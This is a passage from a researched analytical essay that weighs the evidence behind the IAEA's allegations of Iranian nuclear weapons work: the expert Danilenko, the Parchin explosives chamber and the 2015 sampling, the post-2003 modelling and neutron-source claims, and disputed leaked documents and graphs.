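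Kelley's complaint about openness is still reasonable. For four years the public version of a serious accusation gave the wrong location, so Iran could not have disproved it by opening that location to inspectors. The corrected version was no easier to answer, because the Agency named the place without saying where it was.

### Vyacheslav Danilenko

In the 2011 annex, the Agency did not name the foreign expert it thought had helped Iran with the initiation system and the instruments for monitoring it. Within days, *The Washington Post*, citing intelligence reports, identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a 76-year-old born in Russia who held a Ukrainian passport, according to Al Arabiya's *Soviet scientist denies helping Iran to develop atomic bomb after U.S. media*.

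Danilenko had spent about thirty years at Chelyabinsk-70, a Soviet nuclear weapons institute in the Urals. Trend's *Russian scientist denies Iranian nuclear role* (2011) reports that he told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* he was not a nuclear physicist. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the allegation, which concerned explosives.

Danilenko specialised in the physics of explosions. Mark Gorwitz reviewed the open literature on his career for the Institute for Science and International Security (Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*). He places Danilenko in the gas dynamics group at the institute where Danilenko worked. The group studied how materials behave under shock waves. In the early 1960s its members found they could make nanodiamonds, extremely small diamonds with industrial uses, by compressing graphite with explosives. Danilenko took part in this work and later published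 on it.

Porter argued in Global Issues' *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons* (2011) that Danilenko had worked only on nanodiamonds. Gorwitz objects that Danilenko has described his diamond work of 1960–63 but not what else he did at the institute. Gorwitz also cites a paper Danilenko co-wrote in 1989 on measuring shock waves. The paper shows expertise that would be useful to weapon designers, but Gorwitz can say only that Danilenko "would have been exposed to or involved in" weapon research. The London Review of Books' *Old News* describes him as an explosives expert inside the weapon complex whose main interest for almost forty years was nanodiamonds. That description fits the public record better than "weapon scientist" or "diamond maker" alone.

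The Agency checked some of this directly by reading Danilenko's publications and meeting him. It confirmed through three routes, one of them Danilenko himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. Vladimir Padalko, the director of a nanodiamond company where Danilenko had worked, told *Kommersant* that Agency experts had also inspected the company's plant in December 2010, according to a translation in Worldcrunch. Iran later confirmed the stay but said it ended in 2001.

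The three routes confirmed only that the foreign expert had been in Iran. RFE/RL overstated this when it reported that the Agency had confirmed in several ways that Iran used his abilities to develop a precise detonator. In 2015 the Agency made a weaker claim about his role, writing that the information available in 2011 indicated that Iran "could have benefitted" from him.

Danilenko told RFE/RL that the Iranians had asked him to write lectures on making diamonds by detonation, and that he had done nothing else there. He also denied building the chamber at Parchin. If he had known any state secrets, he said, Iran would not have let him leave so freely. But Iran could have learned useful physics from him without telling him what it was for. According to Gorwitz, Danilenko told the Agency that he could not exclude other uses of the information he had provided.

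Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi, who according to Albright headed the Physics Research Centre, hired Danilenko. Albright asks why someone in that position would bother with nanodiamonds. Porter answers that Shahmoradi was then at Sharif University, a natural place for such work because it had an institute meant to become Iran's hub for nanotechnology. But by Porter's own account the institute opened in 2005, ten years after Danilenko first wrote to the Iranian embassy.

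Arms Control Wonk (2014) adds that by March 1994 German intelligence had linked the Physics Research Centre at Sharif to the purchase of nuclear-related materials, but acknowledges that Shahmoradi could have wanted the equipment for the university's physics department. Danilenko's employer may therefore have had military interests, but a defence research centre could want an explosives expert for many kinds of weapon.

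Albright's most specific evidence concerns a device for recording shock waves on a sphere. He told RFE/RL that Iran used it in the 2003 experiment and that Danilenko had described it in a co-written paper more than ten years earlier. That paper was presumably not the 1989 one, which was about electrical contacts, since the annex mentions optical fibres. The Agency also found that details of the experiment were consistent with Danilenko's publications.

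This match would be strong evidence of Danilenko's influence if the experiment took place, although he had left Iran by then. It is much weaker evidence that the experiment took place, because a forger could have read the same papers. Porter makes this argument in Common Dreams' *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) and finds it suspicious that two pieces of intelligence led back to one man and his open publications. An intelligence service that knew of Danilenko's stay would have had an obvious name to use in a forgery. But an Iranian team that he had taught would also have used his methods, so the match doesn't favour forgery either.

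### From the activity to its purpose

In its 2015 final assessment, the Agency found that both technologies had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device". It also acknowledged the growing ordinary use of EBWs and "a small number of alternative applications" for multipoint initiation. Iran could accept almost all of this, because these findings describe what the devices can do and leave open what Iran meant to do with them.

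In August 2014, Amano said that the Agency would need to put all the issues together and assess "the system as a whole". This is sensible because an oil company may use EBWs and a munitions maker may use multipoint initiation, but few organisations would want both of these and a missile chamber redesigned for a spherical payload. Iran objected that there was no system to assess, since the documents behind the allegations had never been authenticated, and that the Agency had agreed to settle the issues step by step.

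Iran's objection is too broad, since Iran had itself confirmed the detonators, the work on multipoint initiation and Danilenko's stay. These admissions made the activities more certain but did much less to establish their purpose, because a country with large arms and oil industries might have all three without wanting a bomb. The evidence that they belonged to one weapon project was the hemispherical experiment, the match between its dimensions and those of the missile payload, and the account of the AMAD Plan. The Agency still depended mainly on Member States for this evidence.

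In 2011 the Agency called the detonators a concern particularly because Iran might use them with the initiation system. Kelley also argues that the system the Agency described would not have needed several detonators firing together. If he is right, the work on simultaneous firing is poor evidence for that design, though engineers sometimes develop a component before settling on the design that will use it.

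Better evidence of purpose would have been ordinary paperwork from the time, such as a budget, an order from the military branch that wanted the safer detonators, or the munitions requirement that Iran dated to the mid-1990s. If its explanations were true, Iran was in the best position to produce such records. For the detonator work of 2000–2003, the supporting evidence the Agency described was a video and two lists of accidents.

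## The explosives chamber at Parchin

The Agency alleged that a building at Parchin, a military explosives complex southeast of Tehran, housed a large steel chamber. Inspectors could check this claim by visiting the site, whereas the dispute over Iran's detonators was mostly about intentions, which they could not observe. They did not get into the building until September 2015, almost four years after the Agency published the claim.

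### The 2011 claim and the visits of 2005

Member States told the IAEA that Iran had built the chamber for hydrodynamic experiments and had put it in place in 2000. In the 2011 annex, the IAEA wrote that Iran had constructed a building around a large cylindrical object at that time. Iran later raised a bank of earth between this building and its neighbour, and the IAEA took this as a sign that high explosives had probably been used in the chamber. The IAEA had obtained commercial satellite images, which it described as "consistent with" this account.

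The Agency said that its independent evidence, including Danilenko's publication, confirmed the cylinder's dimensions, when Iran had built it, and its capacity of up to 70 kilograms of explosive. But the publication could confirm only what Danilenko had designed, not that anybody had installed the design at Parchin. The IAEA was more careful in its 2015 final assessment, writing only that "other information" indicated that the cylinder matched a chamber in the expert's publications. It also disclosed that the Member States' information had included satellite imagery, so some of the pictures came from the same governments as the allegation.

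Iran had allowed the Agency to visit Parchin twice in 2005, after a Member State alleged in the early 2000s that Iran was testing explosives there, possibly together with nuclear material. The *Christian Science Monitor*, quoted by HuffPost, reported that Iran had divided the complex into four sectors. The inspectors could choose any sector and then enter any building in it. They went into more than five buildings on each visit, took samples and found nothing suspicious. They had used satellite images to choose areas of interest, none of which included the building in the 2011 claim. Albright later placed that building more than four kilometres from the facilities they had visited, according to The Express Tribune's *US nuclear expert finds Iran explosive site in imagery*.

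MERIP's *Iran and the IAEA at Parchin* (2013) argues that the Agency's method in 2005 was sounder than its later request for a named building, because Iran could not know in advance where the inspectors would go. Since the alleged tests took place before 2004, any traces should already have been there in 2005. The argument for surprise is good, but surprise only helps if inspectors choose the right building, and Parchin has hundreds. By 2012 the Agency knew which building it wanted to see, but it had lost the advantage of surprise because Iran knew too.

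### The request of 2012 and the works at the site

The Express Tribune reported in March 2012 that Agency officials had asked for access to Parchin on two trips to Iran earlier that year, and that Iran had refused both times. Iran replied that the Agency had already visited the base in 2005. Iran also said, according to an article by Kelley, that the Agency had promised not to ask again.

Iran and the Agency also disagreed about terms. SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, which Kelley wrote in January 2013, explains that Iran wanted to take the questions in a fixed order and close each one after an agreed step, such as a visit. The Agency would not promise in advance to close a question, because new evidence might require it to ask more. Kelley proposed that the Security Council negotiate a visit by an outside team with more experience of weapons. That might have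 answered his doubts about the Agency's expertise, but the team, like the Agency, would have needed Iran's consent.

In March 2012 Nackaerts told diplomats that there might be "ongoing activities" at Parchin, citing an unnamed Member State, according to Truthout's *How the Media Got the Parchin Access Story Wrong*. Porter (2012), in *Alleged Photos of Clean-up*, reports that Paul Brannan of Albright's institute cautioned that nobody could tell from a particular satellite picture whether people were cleaning up or doing regular work.

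A series of pictures taken that summer was more informative. Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear developments at PMC, Iran* dates the main changes:

- By 21 June, Iran had razed two buildings and was removing debris from one of them, and water was running from an object near the suspect building.
- By 25 July, demolition and earthmoving had spread over some 25 hectares.
- By 15 August, pink material covered the suspect building and another one 140 metres to the north.

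In July, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* reported that no trace remained of one demolished building or of the roads inside the perimeter. In August, the institute's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* suggested that the pink covers might hide further cleaning or keep contaminated dust from spreading during demolition. The suspect building remained standing, but the Agency later wrote that Iran appeared to have removed, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of its roof. The Agency counted five other buildings or structures that Iran had demolished. Reuters reported that Amano told a news conference that it "may no longer be possible to find anything".

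Kelley thought that most of this was ordinary construction. In *Kelley on Parchin* (2012), he argued that almost all the earthmoving in the early pictures was outside the fence, and that part of it looked like the foundation of a new structure. Jeffrey Lewis, who published the piece, called his own view "more jaded". In 2013 Kelley identified the pink material as foam insulation for buildings that were getting new roofs. He could find only one demolished outbuilding, probably a garage, where the Agency counted five. He also noted that workers had not disturbed the ground just west of the building, including a rocky slope about six metres away where uranium from any tests would have settled.

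The untouched slope is good evidence against the idea that Iran moved 25 hectares of earth to remove contamination. But Kelley also explained that inspectors would take samples inside the building rather than from the soil, since all soil contains natural uranium. The work on the building therefore matters more than the condition of the slope, and Kelley acknowledged that the refurbishment might include attempts to clean the interior.

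It is harder to explain why Iran did this work after the Agency had asked to see the building. Kelley writes that the renovation had already begun when the Agency first asked, but he dates the request to 2011. The Agency dates its first request for this location to February 2012 and says the work came after it. Iran could have delayed even a genuine renovation until after a visit. Kelley suggests in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* that Iran wanted to test the quality of the Agency's intelligence. He gives no direct evidence for this, and Iran would have given up its best chance of showing that the building's use was innocent.

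### Whether the chamber made sense

Kelley's main technical objection was that a chamber of this capacity did not suit the alleged tests. In an interview quoted by Global Issues in 2011, he said that a full hydrodynamic test of a weapon design would use far more explosive than the chamber could contain. He later said that it was also much too large for experiments on a neutron source. He called the chamber, if it existed at all, a "white elephant".

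Kelley also saw no need for a chamber. Weapon designers normally do such tests outdoors, and Pakistan used tunnels in the 1980s. The usual explanation was that Iran wanted to hide traces of uranium, but he doubted that Iran knew in the late 1990s how sensitive the Agency's sampling would become. A chamber would also hide the traces poorly, because soot and uranium would escape into the building whenever somebody opened the door. The multipoint initiation experiments that the Agency linked to the chamber use no uranium, so they would leave no such traces.

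Kelley's last group of objections concerned construction. The alleged steel vessel was about 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across, with a block of reinforced concrete around part of it. Danilenko wrote that he was designing such a chamber in 1999 and 2000, which left only months to make and install it. Kelley thought that few countries could make a vessel that large, and that Iran was not one of them. His estimates of its weight vary from 100 tons or more to over 300 tonnes, and in September 2015 he put it at 200. With the 70 to 100 millimetre walls he assumed, the steel would weigh roughly 170 to 240 tonnes, so his 2015 estimate is about right.

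Many of these arguments show only that the chamber would have been a strange choice, and Iran may have made it anyway. Danilenko, whom Iran had hired, specialised in explosions inside chambers and might well have recommended one. The objection about capacity is strongest against the annex's general claim about hydrodynamic experiments. But the annex also compared the chamber's 70-kilogram capacity with the narrower hemispherical initiation experiment of 2003, and Kelley's point about a complete weapon does not rule out that kind of test. The short construction time is a better reason for doubt, but Danilenko had been in Iran since about 1996, so work could have started before he finished the design he later published.

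*New Information about the Parchin Site*, from Albright's institute (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018), argues that the site was suitable for explosive tests because berms protected all the buildings close to the chamber, as a safety engineer would want, and because a closed chamber allows careful measurement in controlled conditions. Kelley had called the berm beside the suspect building one of the smallest at Parchin, and thought it could equally well stop the beam of an industrial X-ray machine. He also found it odd that a secret test site would be next to a main road, about 200 metres from the edge of the complex.

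Kelley had a stronger case against the drawing of the chamber that the Associated Press published in 2012. It shows four long fins running along the cylinder, but Kelley says any reinforcement would go around it. Danilenko's book has a blurred photograph of a smaller chamber lying on wooden timbers. Kelley thinks an artist copied the photograph, mistook a timber for a fin and added three more. If so, the drawing did not come from an eyewitness. But Heinonen told the Associated Press that the drawing was "very similar" to a photograph he had recently seen and believed to be of the chamber. A government that had such a photograph might have released a drawing instead to protect its source, so a bad drawing is only weak evidence that there was no chamber.

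### Danilenko's denial

Porter reported in the Global Issues article that Danilenko had firmly denied helping to build the chamber, and cited Danilenko's interview with RFE/RL. RFE/RL's written account does not mention a chamber, although Danilenko's claim that he did nothing in Iran beyond the diamond lectures would rule out building one. Diplomats told the Associated Press that his business partner, Padalko, had told Agency investigators that Danilenko helped to build a large steel chamber to contain explosions. Porter suspects that the diplomats confused a chamber for making diamonds with one for testing weapons.

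One of the diplomats said the Parchin chamber was much too large for making diamonds. Porter notes that the last chamber Danilenko patented, in 1992, was for only 10 kilograms of explosive. But the larger chamber in Danilenko's book was also for diamonds, and according to Albright and colleagues it could withstand repeated explosions of up to 70 kilograms. So capacity alone doesn't show whether a chamber was for diamonds or weapons. Albright conceded in November 2011 that the Agency had not established what part, if any, Danilenko played in the Parchin chamber.

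Diamond production would have been Iran's easiest innocent explanation for a chamber, since Iran had already given it as the reason Danilenko came. Iran instead said that the building at Parchin was a chemical store, a claim that was easier to test.

### The sampling arrangement of September 2015

In July 2015, Iran and the Agency agreed on the Road-map and a separate, confidential arrangement for Parchin. The Associated Press (AP) published what it said was a draft of the arrangement and reported that Iran would use its own inspectors at the site. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this report an unfounded challenge to the Agency's credibility. War on the Rocks showed that the AP had changed its story, first reporting that Iran might keep Agency staff off the site and later that Agency staff would monitor Iranian personnel there.

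In September Amano confirmed that Iranians had swiped the surfaces to collect the samples. In an IAEA statement, he said the Agency had let states help in this way before and could vouch for the samples. In remarks on the IAEA website, his head of safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, divided the process into twelve steps and said Iran had taken part in one.

Reports differed on where the inspectors were during the sampling. Western diplomats had said that Agency experts at Parchin would oversee the work, according to Reuters' *Samples taken at Iran's Parchin military site*. The Jordan Times then reported that no international monitors had been physically present. Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, describe monitoring by video, still cameras and satellite positioning. Heinonen (2015), in *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, thought that the inspectors might have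 watched a live feed from elsewhere, or only received recordings and then told the Iranians where to swipe. He wrote that the public did not know which.

Heinonen was one of the main critics of these terms of access. Before the results came out, he said in an interview excerpted in Human Rights Voices' *Parchin inspection plan won't work, IAEA's credibility on the line* that the inspectors had to visit the site and take samples themselves. He also objected to the secrecy, pointing out in a passage quoted by The Tower that the Agency had shared the 2007 work plan with all its members and had described its methods for particular facilities at open symposia. The Tower also reported that he, Albright and Serena Kelleher-Vergantini had argued in a paper that remote monitoring had undermined the Agency's ability to address its concerns.

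Cameras and positioning data can show where a technician took a sample, and an unbroken chain of custody can show that nobody swapped it afterwards. Someone watching on a screen will find it harder to judge how thoroughly the technician wiped a surface, or to notice a crack where dust has collected. The results did not support Iran's account. If they had, these weaknesses would have mattered more, because critics could have blamed the sampling.

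### What the Agency found

Amano and Varjoranta entered the building on 20 September, after the sampling. Amano told reporters it was the Agency's first visit to the location (Amano, 2015, *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*). They saw no chamber or associated equipment, but they did see a floor with an unusual cross-section, a ventilation system that appeared incomplete and signs of recent refurbishment.

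Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The Agency's analysis of the samples did not detect explosive compounds, or the chemicals used to make them, that would have indicated long-term storage. It found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, but judged that these were too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

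In October, Iran challenged the Agency's satellite pictures by showing an aerial photograph. The Agency then acquired new images from several sources, one of them commercial, which supported the earlier indications of a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. These images were important because Kelley had argued that the imagery mentioned in the annex showed only a building. But a satellite picture can't show whether the cylinder was an explosives chamber or some other large vessel.

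The Agency concluded that the information did not support Iran's statements about the building, and that the cylinder was not there on 20 September 2015. It also judged that Iran's work there since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened. Kelley had said that the final report might have to contradict the annex. Instead, the Agency repeated the claim about the cylinder but did not say it had found proof of an explosives test.

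Neither side could treat the empty building as confirmation, because three years of works had removed most of its value as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst puts the odds that the chamber once stood there at 3 to 2, or 60%. If Iran had left the building alone, the analyst might give a real chamber only a 10% chance of having disappeared before the visit. A building that never had one would certainly be empty. Finding it empty would then reduce the odds to

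3/2 × 0.10 = 0.15

which is a probability of about 13%. After the works, the chance that a real chamber would be gone might be 90%, and the odds become

3/2 × 0.90 = 1.35

or about 57%, hardly lower than before. If there had never been a chamber, Iran therefore destroyed evidence that could have cleared it.

The works also make the sampling results harder to interpret. A refurbishment thorough enough to remove uranium dust might also have removed traces of stored chemicals, so their absence does not disprove Iran's account. Finding only two uranium particles is equally weak evidence that no uranium was used in the building. Kelley noted that inspectors in Syria had found many such particles at a site that the government had bulldozed. But most of those came from a neighbouring building, and at Parchin the Agency entered only the building that Iran had refurbished.

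Kelley thought it very unlikely that Iran had removed a chamber. He estimated that workers would have had to break up a 700-tonne concrete block, cut the steel into pieces and truck everything away. He wrote in September 2015 that no satellite images showed dozens of workers and dump trucks at the site for long enough. But in his earlier article, he had inferred from the cars and trucks in photographs that dozens of people had at times worked on the renovation. The Agency had also seen Iran remove parts of the walls and roof, which would have made it easier to get heavy pieces out. The odd floor might indicate that something large had stood on it, although the Agency did not say so.

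### The photographs released in 2018

The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 included photographs said to show the chamber in place, partly inside a large concrete block. Albright and colleagues compared them with satellite images and listed nine matching features, including doors, vents and the concrete-faced berm. In the photographs, the chamber is slightly east of the building's centre line, as it is in a satellite image from 2000. They also wrote that the Agency had received at least one image of the chamber early in the dispute and had not published it, which would mean that the Agency had better evidence than it could make public.

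Other photographs from the archive show workers making a large chamber at an unidentified factory. Albright and colleagues think it was probably the Azarab plant in Arak, which makes boilers and pressure vessels. Kelley had looked at that company's website and found no sign that it could do such work. If the photographs are genuine, he was wrong about Iran's ability to build the chamber, and Iran's account of the building was false. The photographs don't show how the chamber was used, so they don't refute his objection that it was a poor tool for weapon tests.

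According to the same archive, a second building at the site, Taleghan 2, contained a smaller chamber and an X-ray system for filming explosions. The Agency did not visit it in 2015. Israel bombed the building in October 2024 (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Taleghan 2*, 2024). Iran then began building there again, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* identified a possible new chamber in images from late 2025. By January 2026 Iran had covered the new structures with concrete, according to the Institute (2026).

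## Computer modelling and the neutron source: claims of work after 2003

According to the IAEA, Iran used the building at Parchin until late 2003, and most of the other allegations in the 2011 annex also concern that year or earlier. On that evidence alone, Iran might have had a weapon programme and given it up. But the IAEA wrote in the main report that some of the activities "may still be ongoing", based on a handful of claims about later years. The two most important were that Iran had modelled the core of a bomb on computers in 2008 and 2009, and that it had continued to work on a neutron source after 2004. Two Member States supplied the first claim and one supplied the second.

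The claims of work after 2003 mattered most in 2011 because governments would respond very differently to an active weapon programme than to an abandoned one. The Christian Science Monitor based its headline, *Report says Iran nuclear weapons work continued til 2009*, on the modelling claim, which the Agency had called a "particular concern".

### The US estimate of 2007

In the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), US intelligence agencies jointly judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 and that the halt had lasted at least several years. They had only moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. Because of gaps in the intelligence, the Department of Energy and the Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme.

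The intelligence agencies explained these terms, but the IAEA did not explain its own wording in the annex. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. The agencies also defined the "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization, and secret uranium conversion and enrichment.

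The estimate used intelligence available up to 31 October 2007, so it does not contradict the claim about modelling in 2008 and 2009. It does conflict with the claim about the neutron source, because Iran allegedly began a new phase of that work in about 2006. The conflict is limited, since a judgement made with moderate confidence can easily be wrong. The agencies also believed that since 2003 Iran had been doing research for commercial and conventional military purposes, some of which would be of limited use for nuclear weapons. They might have put some of the later activities in that category.

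In an essay that SIPRI republished in 2012, Kelley pointed out that intelligence officials rarely feel able to say a programme has ended, so their information in this case was presumably very good. That is a reasonable inference, but in 2005 the same agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Israel disagreed with the new estimate and believed that the work had continued on a smaller scale, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*. American intelligence kept to its view in later years, as Brookings' *Israeli intelligence coup could help Trump fix the Iran deal* notes.

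### The modelling and neutron source claims

The two Member States told the IAEA that Iran had modelled spherical parts of a highly enriched uranium core under shock compression. They said the studies were meant to calculate how neutrons would behave in the compressed material and how large the resulting explosion would be. The Agency had seen the results and wrote that it knew of no use for such studies other than a nuclear explosive. Detonators, the subject of other claims, have ordinary uses. If the calculations were Iranian, their purpose was hardly in doubt, so the main question was who had made them.

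The annex also includes earlier claims about modelling. One state reported that in 1997 Iranian representatives had asked an institute in a nuclear-weapon state for training in neutron calculations and in how shock waves affect metals. Iran replied in May 2008 that nothing supported this. According to another report, Fakhrizadeh's organisation arranged in 2005 to set up a centre for hydrodynamic calculations and a databank on how materials behave under pressure. A different state reported that a senior official in the organisation had asked Shahid Beheshti University that year for help with calculations about a uranium sphere compressed by explosives.

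Agency staff found papers by researchers at that university and at Amir Kabir University on the movement of neutrons through materials. They also found Iranian papers on modelling explosions. The Agency acknowledged that such studies are common in reactor physics and conventional weapons research. The papers showed that Iran had people with relevant skills, but not that anyone had used those skills to design a bomb.

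One state told the Agency that work on the neutron source may have continued after 2004. It said that Iran had begun a four-year programme in about 2006 to further validate the design, partly using a non-nuclear material to avoid contamination. The Agency also said that the capsule design described in the earlier allegations was consistent with information the Khan network had allegedly given Iran. The match could mean that Iranian engineers had followed the network's design, but a matching description could also have come from outside Iran, because the Agency had obtained a similar package of information from Libya and a Member State had files from the network's computers.

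The Agency said the place where Iran allegedly tested the source had been cleaned afterwards, but did not name the place. In April 2012 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in a report carried by Arms Control Wonk (2012), quoted a person associated with a Western intelligence agency who said the Agency had "solid evidence" of such a test at Parchin. A source from another Western country said only that Nackaerts suspected it. The Agency declined to comment, and the annex does not connect the neutron source with Parchin.

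Kelley counted only three pieces of dated evidence for work after 2003: the modelling, the four-year neutron programme, and the experiments with a smaller version of the hemispherical explosive system. He left out the two reports about 2005. But he was right that the evidence was thin, and the Agency linked the experiments with the smaller system to non-nuclear applications.

The Agency did not need all these claims to be true in order to say that some work had continued. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gives each of three claims a 40% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

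1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.784

or about 78%. If all three came from one informant who was either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance remains 40%. Several weak reports can therefore support a general statement quite well while leaving each specific allegation doubtful, but only if they have separate origins. Even the higher figure would apply only to work at some time after 2003. A four-year programme that began in about 2006 would have ended in about 2010, so the annex contained no dated technical work that was still going on in November 2011.

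### The document published by The Times

Philp (2009) had already reported in *Secret document exposes Iran’s nuclear trigger*, published on 14 December 2009, that *The Times* of London had obtained notes describing a four-year plan to test a neutron initiator, another name for the neutron source. The two-page Persian document was undated, but foreign intelligence agencies dated it to early 2007. An "Asian intelligence source" told the newspaper that his country also believed the work was under way then.

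Other agencies were more cautious. According to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Tidy memo in Persian is scrutinized by spy agencies* (2009), intelligence officials had not yet authenticated the document, and the CIA had not said whether it believed the document was real. An American official said the information had been circulating for "well over a year". He thought a genuine document would show only that Iran had at some point been interested in testing an initiator. A date of 2007 would mean much more, because it would show that the US estimate was wrong. The Institute for Science and International Security urged caution about the date in particular, and noted that the text did not mention nuclear weapons.

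*The Times* had presented the Persian text as a photocopy of the document. On 3 January 2010 one of its columnists, Oliver Kamm, admitted that it was "a retyped version of the relevant parts", as IPS's *IRAN* reports. Kamm explained that the original could have led the Iranian authorities to the source of the leak. Two days later the Institute for Science and International Security's *Questions and Answers regarding Iranian document* (2010) reported that the newspaper's source had removed the headings and retyped the text, and had told *The Times* about these changes. The institute understood that the source had given the document to the Agency and several governments in a different form.

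Porter, writing for IPS, objected that anyone who edited and retyped a document could also have added the material about a neutron initiator. This is true and makes the published text almost useless for judging authenticity. He also objected that the source could simply have blacked out the copy number, but this is a weaker argument because an organisation can also trace a leak through small differences in wording.

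Porter found another problem in a second document the newspaper published, which bore Fakhrizadeh's signature and was dated 29 December 2005. *The Times* said the neutron paper came from a "Centre for Preparedness at the Institute of Applied Physics", within Fakhrizadeh's organisation. However, a translation of the second document's list of recipients includes a centre for preparedness but no Institute of Applied Physics. Porter thinks the newspaper misread a chart showing two separate bodies. Such a mistake would not show that either document was false.

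Philip Giraldi, a former CIA official, made the strongest public claim of forgery. He told IPS that US intelligence had judged the document to be a fabrication, but he relied on unnamed sources, and the US government never confirmed it. The institute answered the suspicion by reporting that officials from several governments had unanimously told it the source was unlikely to risk its credibility on a forgery. The risk of public exposure was small because no outsider had the original, but the overall risk was larger if the Agency and other governments really did have a better version to examine.

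### ElBaradei's doubts and Kelley's argument

According to an IPS article by Porter, ElBaradei recalls in *The Age of Deception* that Israel gave the Agency further Iranian documents directly in the summer of 2009, including a two-page paper in Farsi about a four-year programme to produce a neutron initiator. This description closely fits the document that *The Times* published that December.

That September, the IAEA stated in *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) that it had "no concrete proof" of a past or present nuclear weapon programme in Iran. The Israeli material had evidently not changed the Agency's view. Porter writes that ElBaradei also resisted American and European pressure to publish an annex on this and other documents. Citing one unnamed former official, he adds that Amano told colleagues he had promised Washington such an annex in return for its support for his candidacy.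 If true, this would help explain why the annex appeared in 2011, but it would not show whether the annex was accurate.

In the essay republished by SIPRI, Kelley says that ElBaradei rejected the two-page document because it had no chain of custody, clear source, markings or date of issue. Kelley adds that its errors of style suggested that the writer was not a native Farsi speaker, and that it seemed to have been typed with Arabic software. It reminded him of documents that the Agency received from the *Sunday Times* in 1995, purporting to show that Iraq had resumed its weapon programme. The Agency quickly found them to be forgeries, and inspections later that year confirmed that Iraq had not resumed the work.

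The retyping may explain some of these faults. A source that removed the headings would also have removed the markings, and a typist with Arabic software could have introduced the odd characters into a genuine text. Retyping explains the unnatural Farsi less well, unless the typist also rewrote sentences. Kelley says these faults were in the document the Agency received, but the institute believed that the Agency's version differed from the published one, so it is unclear which version had them. The comparison with 1995 is a good reason to check carefully, but it is not evidence about who wrote the Iranian paper.

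In his review of ElBaradei's memoir for The New York Review of Books, Albright defended the Agency's wider body of evidence, arguing that its detail and complexity made forgery the least likely explanation. That may be a good argument for the authenticity of a thousand pages of engineering reports, but it gives little reason to think a two-page plan is authentic.

He also criticised ElBaradei for too readily discounting evidence of secret nuclear work. After Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, ElBaradei said that his experts thought it unlikely to have been a nuclear facility. After he left, the Agency concluded that it was very likely a reactor. The Syrian case is a fair warning against treating ElBaradei's doubts as proof of forgery. In the passage Albright quotes, ElBaradei wrote that he could not reach a verdict on the documents supplied by US intelligence without verifying them.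 He did not call them false, and wrote that if all were authentic, Iran had very probably done weaponization studies.

Kelley thinks the annex's neutron claim describes the same work as the two-page document. Both describe four years of work using a non-nuclear substitute, but the annex dates the start of the work to about 2006, while the agencies dated the document to early 2007. He concedes he does not know what source the Agency relied on. The Agency may have had other evidence or changed its mind about the document. Either way, Kelley was right that it should have mentioned the earlier doubts and explained why it now thought the claim credible.

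He suspected that Iran might still have a weapon programme, and wanted the Agency to prove it with current, solid information.

### The graph leaked in 2012

On 27 November 2012, a year after the annex appeared, the Associated Press (2012) published a leaked diagram that seemed to give outsiders their first look at the modelling evidence. The AP said the diagram came from Iranian computer simulations of a nuclear explosion. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had supplied it to strengthen the case for stopping the programme, on condition that the AP did not name them or their country. The curve showed an explosion of just over 50 kilotons, about three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Soltanieh said that he had not heard of the project, and the IAEA declined to comment.

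Within days, the physicists Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) found a "massive error" in the diagram and wrote that even an authentic version would not prove that Iran had a weapon programme. The Associated Press explained in a further report, *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, that the graph's figures and units implied an explosion of nearly 2 million kilotons, compared with 57,000 kilotons for the largest bomb ever tested.

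Albright suggested that the vertical axis had the wrong label. It gave the power in kilotons per second, but the numbers made sense as joules per 10 nanoseconds (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second). A kiloton is about 4.18 trillion joules, so

1 kiloton per second = 41,800 joules per 10 nanoseconds

Reading the numbers in the wrong unit would make the explosion look 41,800 times too large:

50 × 41,800 = 2,090,000 kilotons

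This is close to the figure the experts had calculated, so one wrong label accounts for almost all of the error. The numbers were consistent with a 50-kiloton explosion, but they were not evidence of who had plotted them.

A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the Agency suspected an Iranian physicist, Majid Shahriari, of deliberately simplifying the diagram so that officials could understand it. The Agency also had a spreadsheet, thought to be Shahriari's, with data that gave the right yield. Assassins had killed Shahriari in November 2010. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report had also named him as one of the two scientists behind the alleged neutron source experiment.

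In an IPS report carried by Common Dreams (2012), Butt pointed out that the spreadsheet could have been made from the same data as the graph, and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed. Kemp also told IPS he suspected that the graph was adapted from one in the open literature. Albright argued that the curve resembled the output of a real weapons code published in 1972. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress replied in WMD Junction's *A Graphic Distraction* that the leaked curve took far too long to reach its peak. They added that even a perfect match would not show who had drawn it, since a forger could copy a published curve as easily as an Iranian scientist could.

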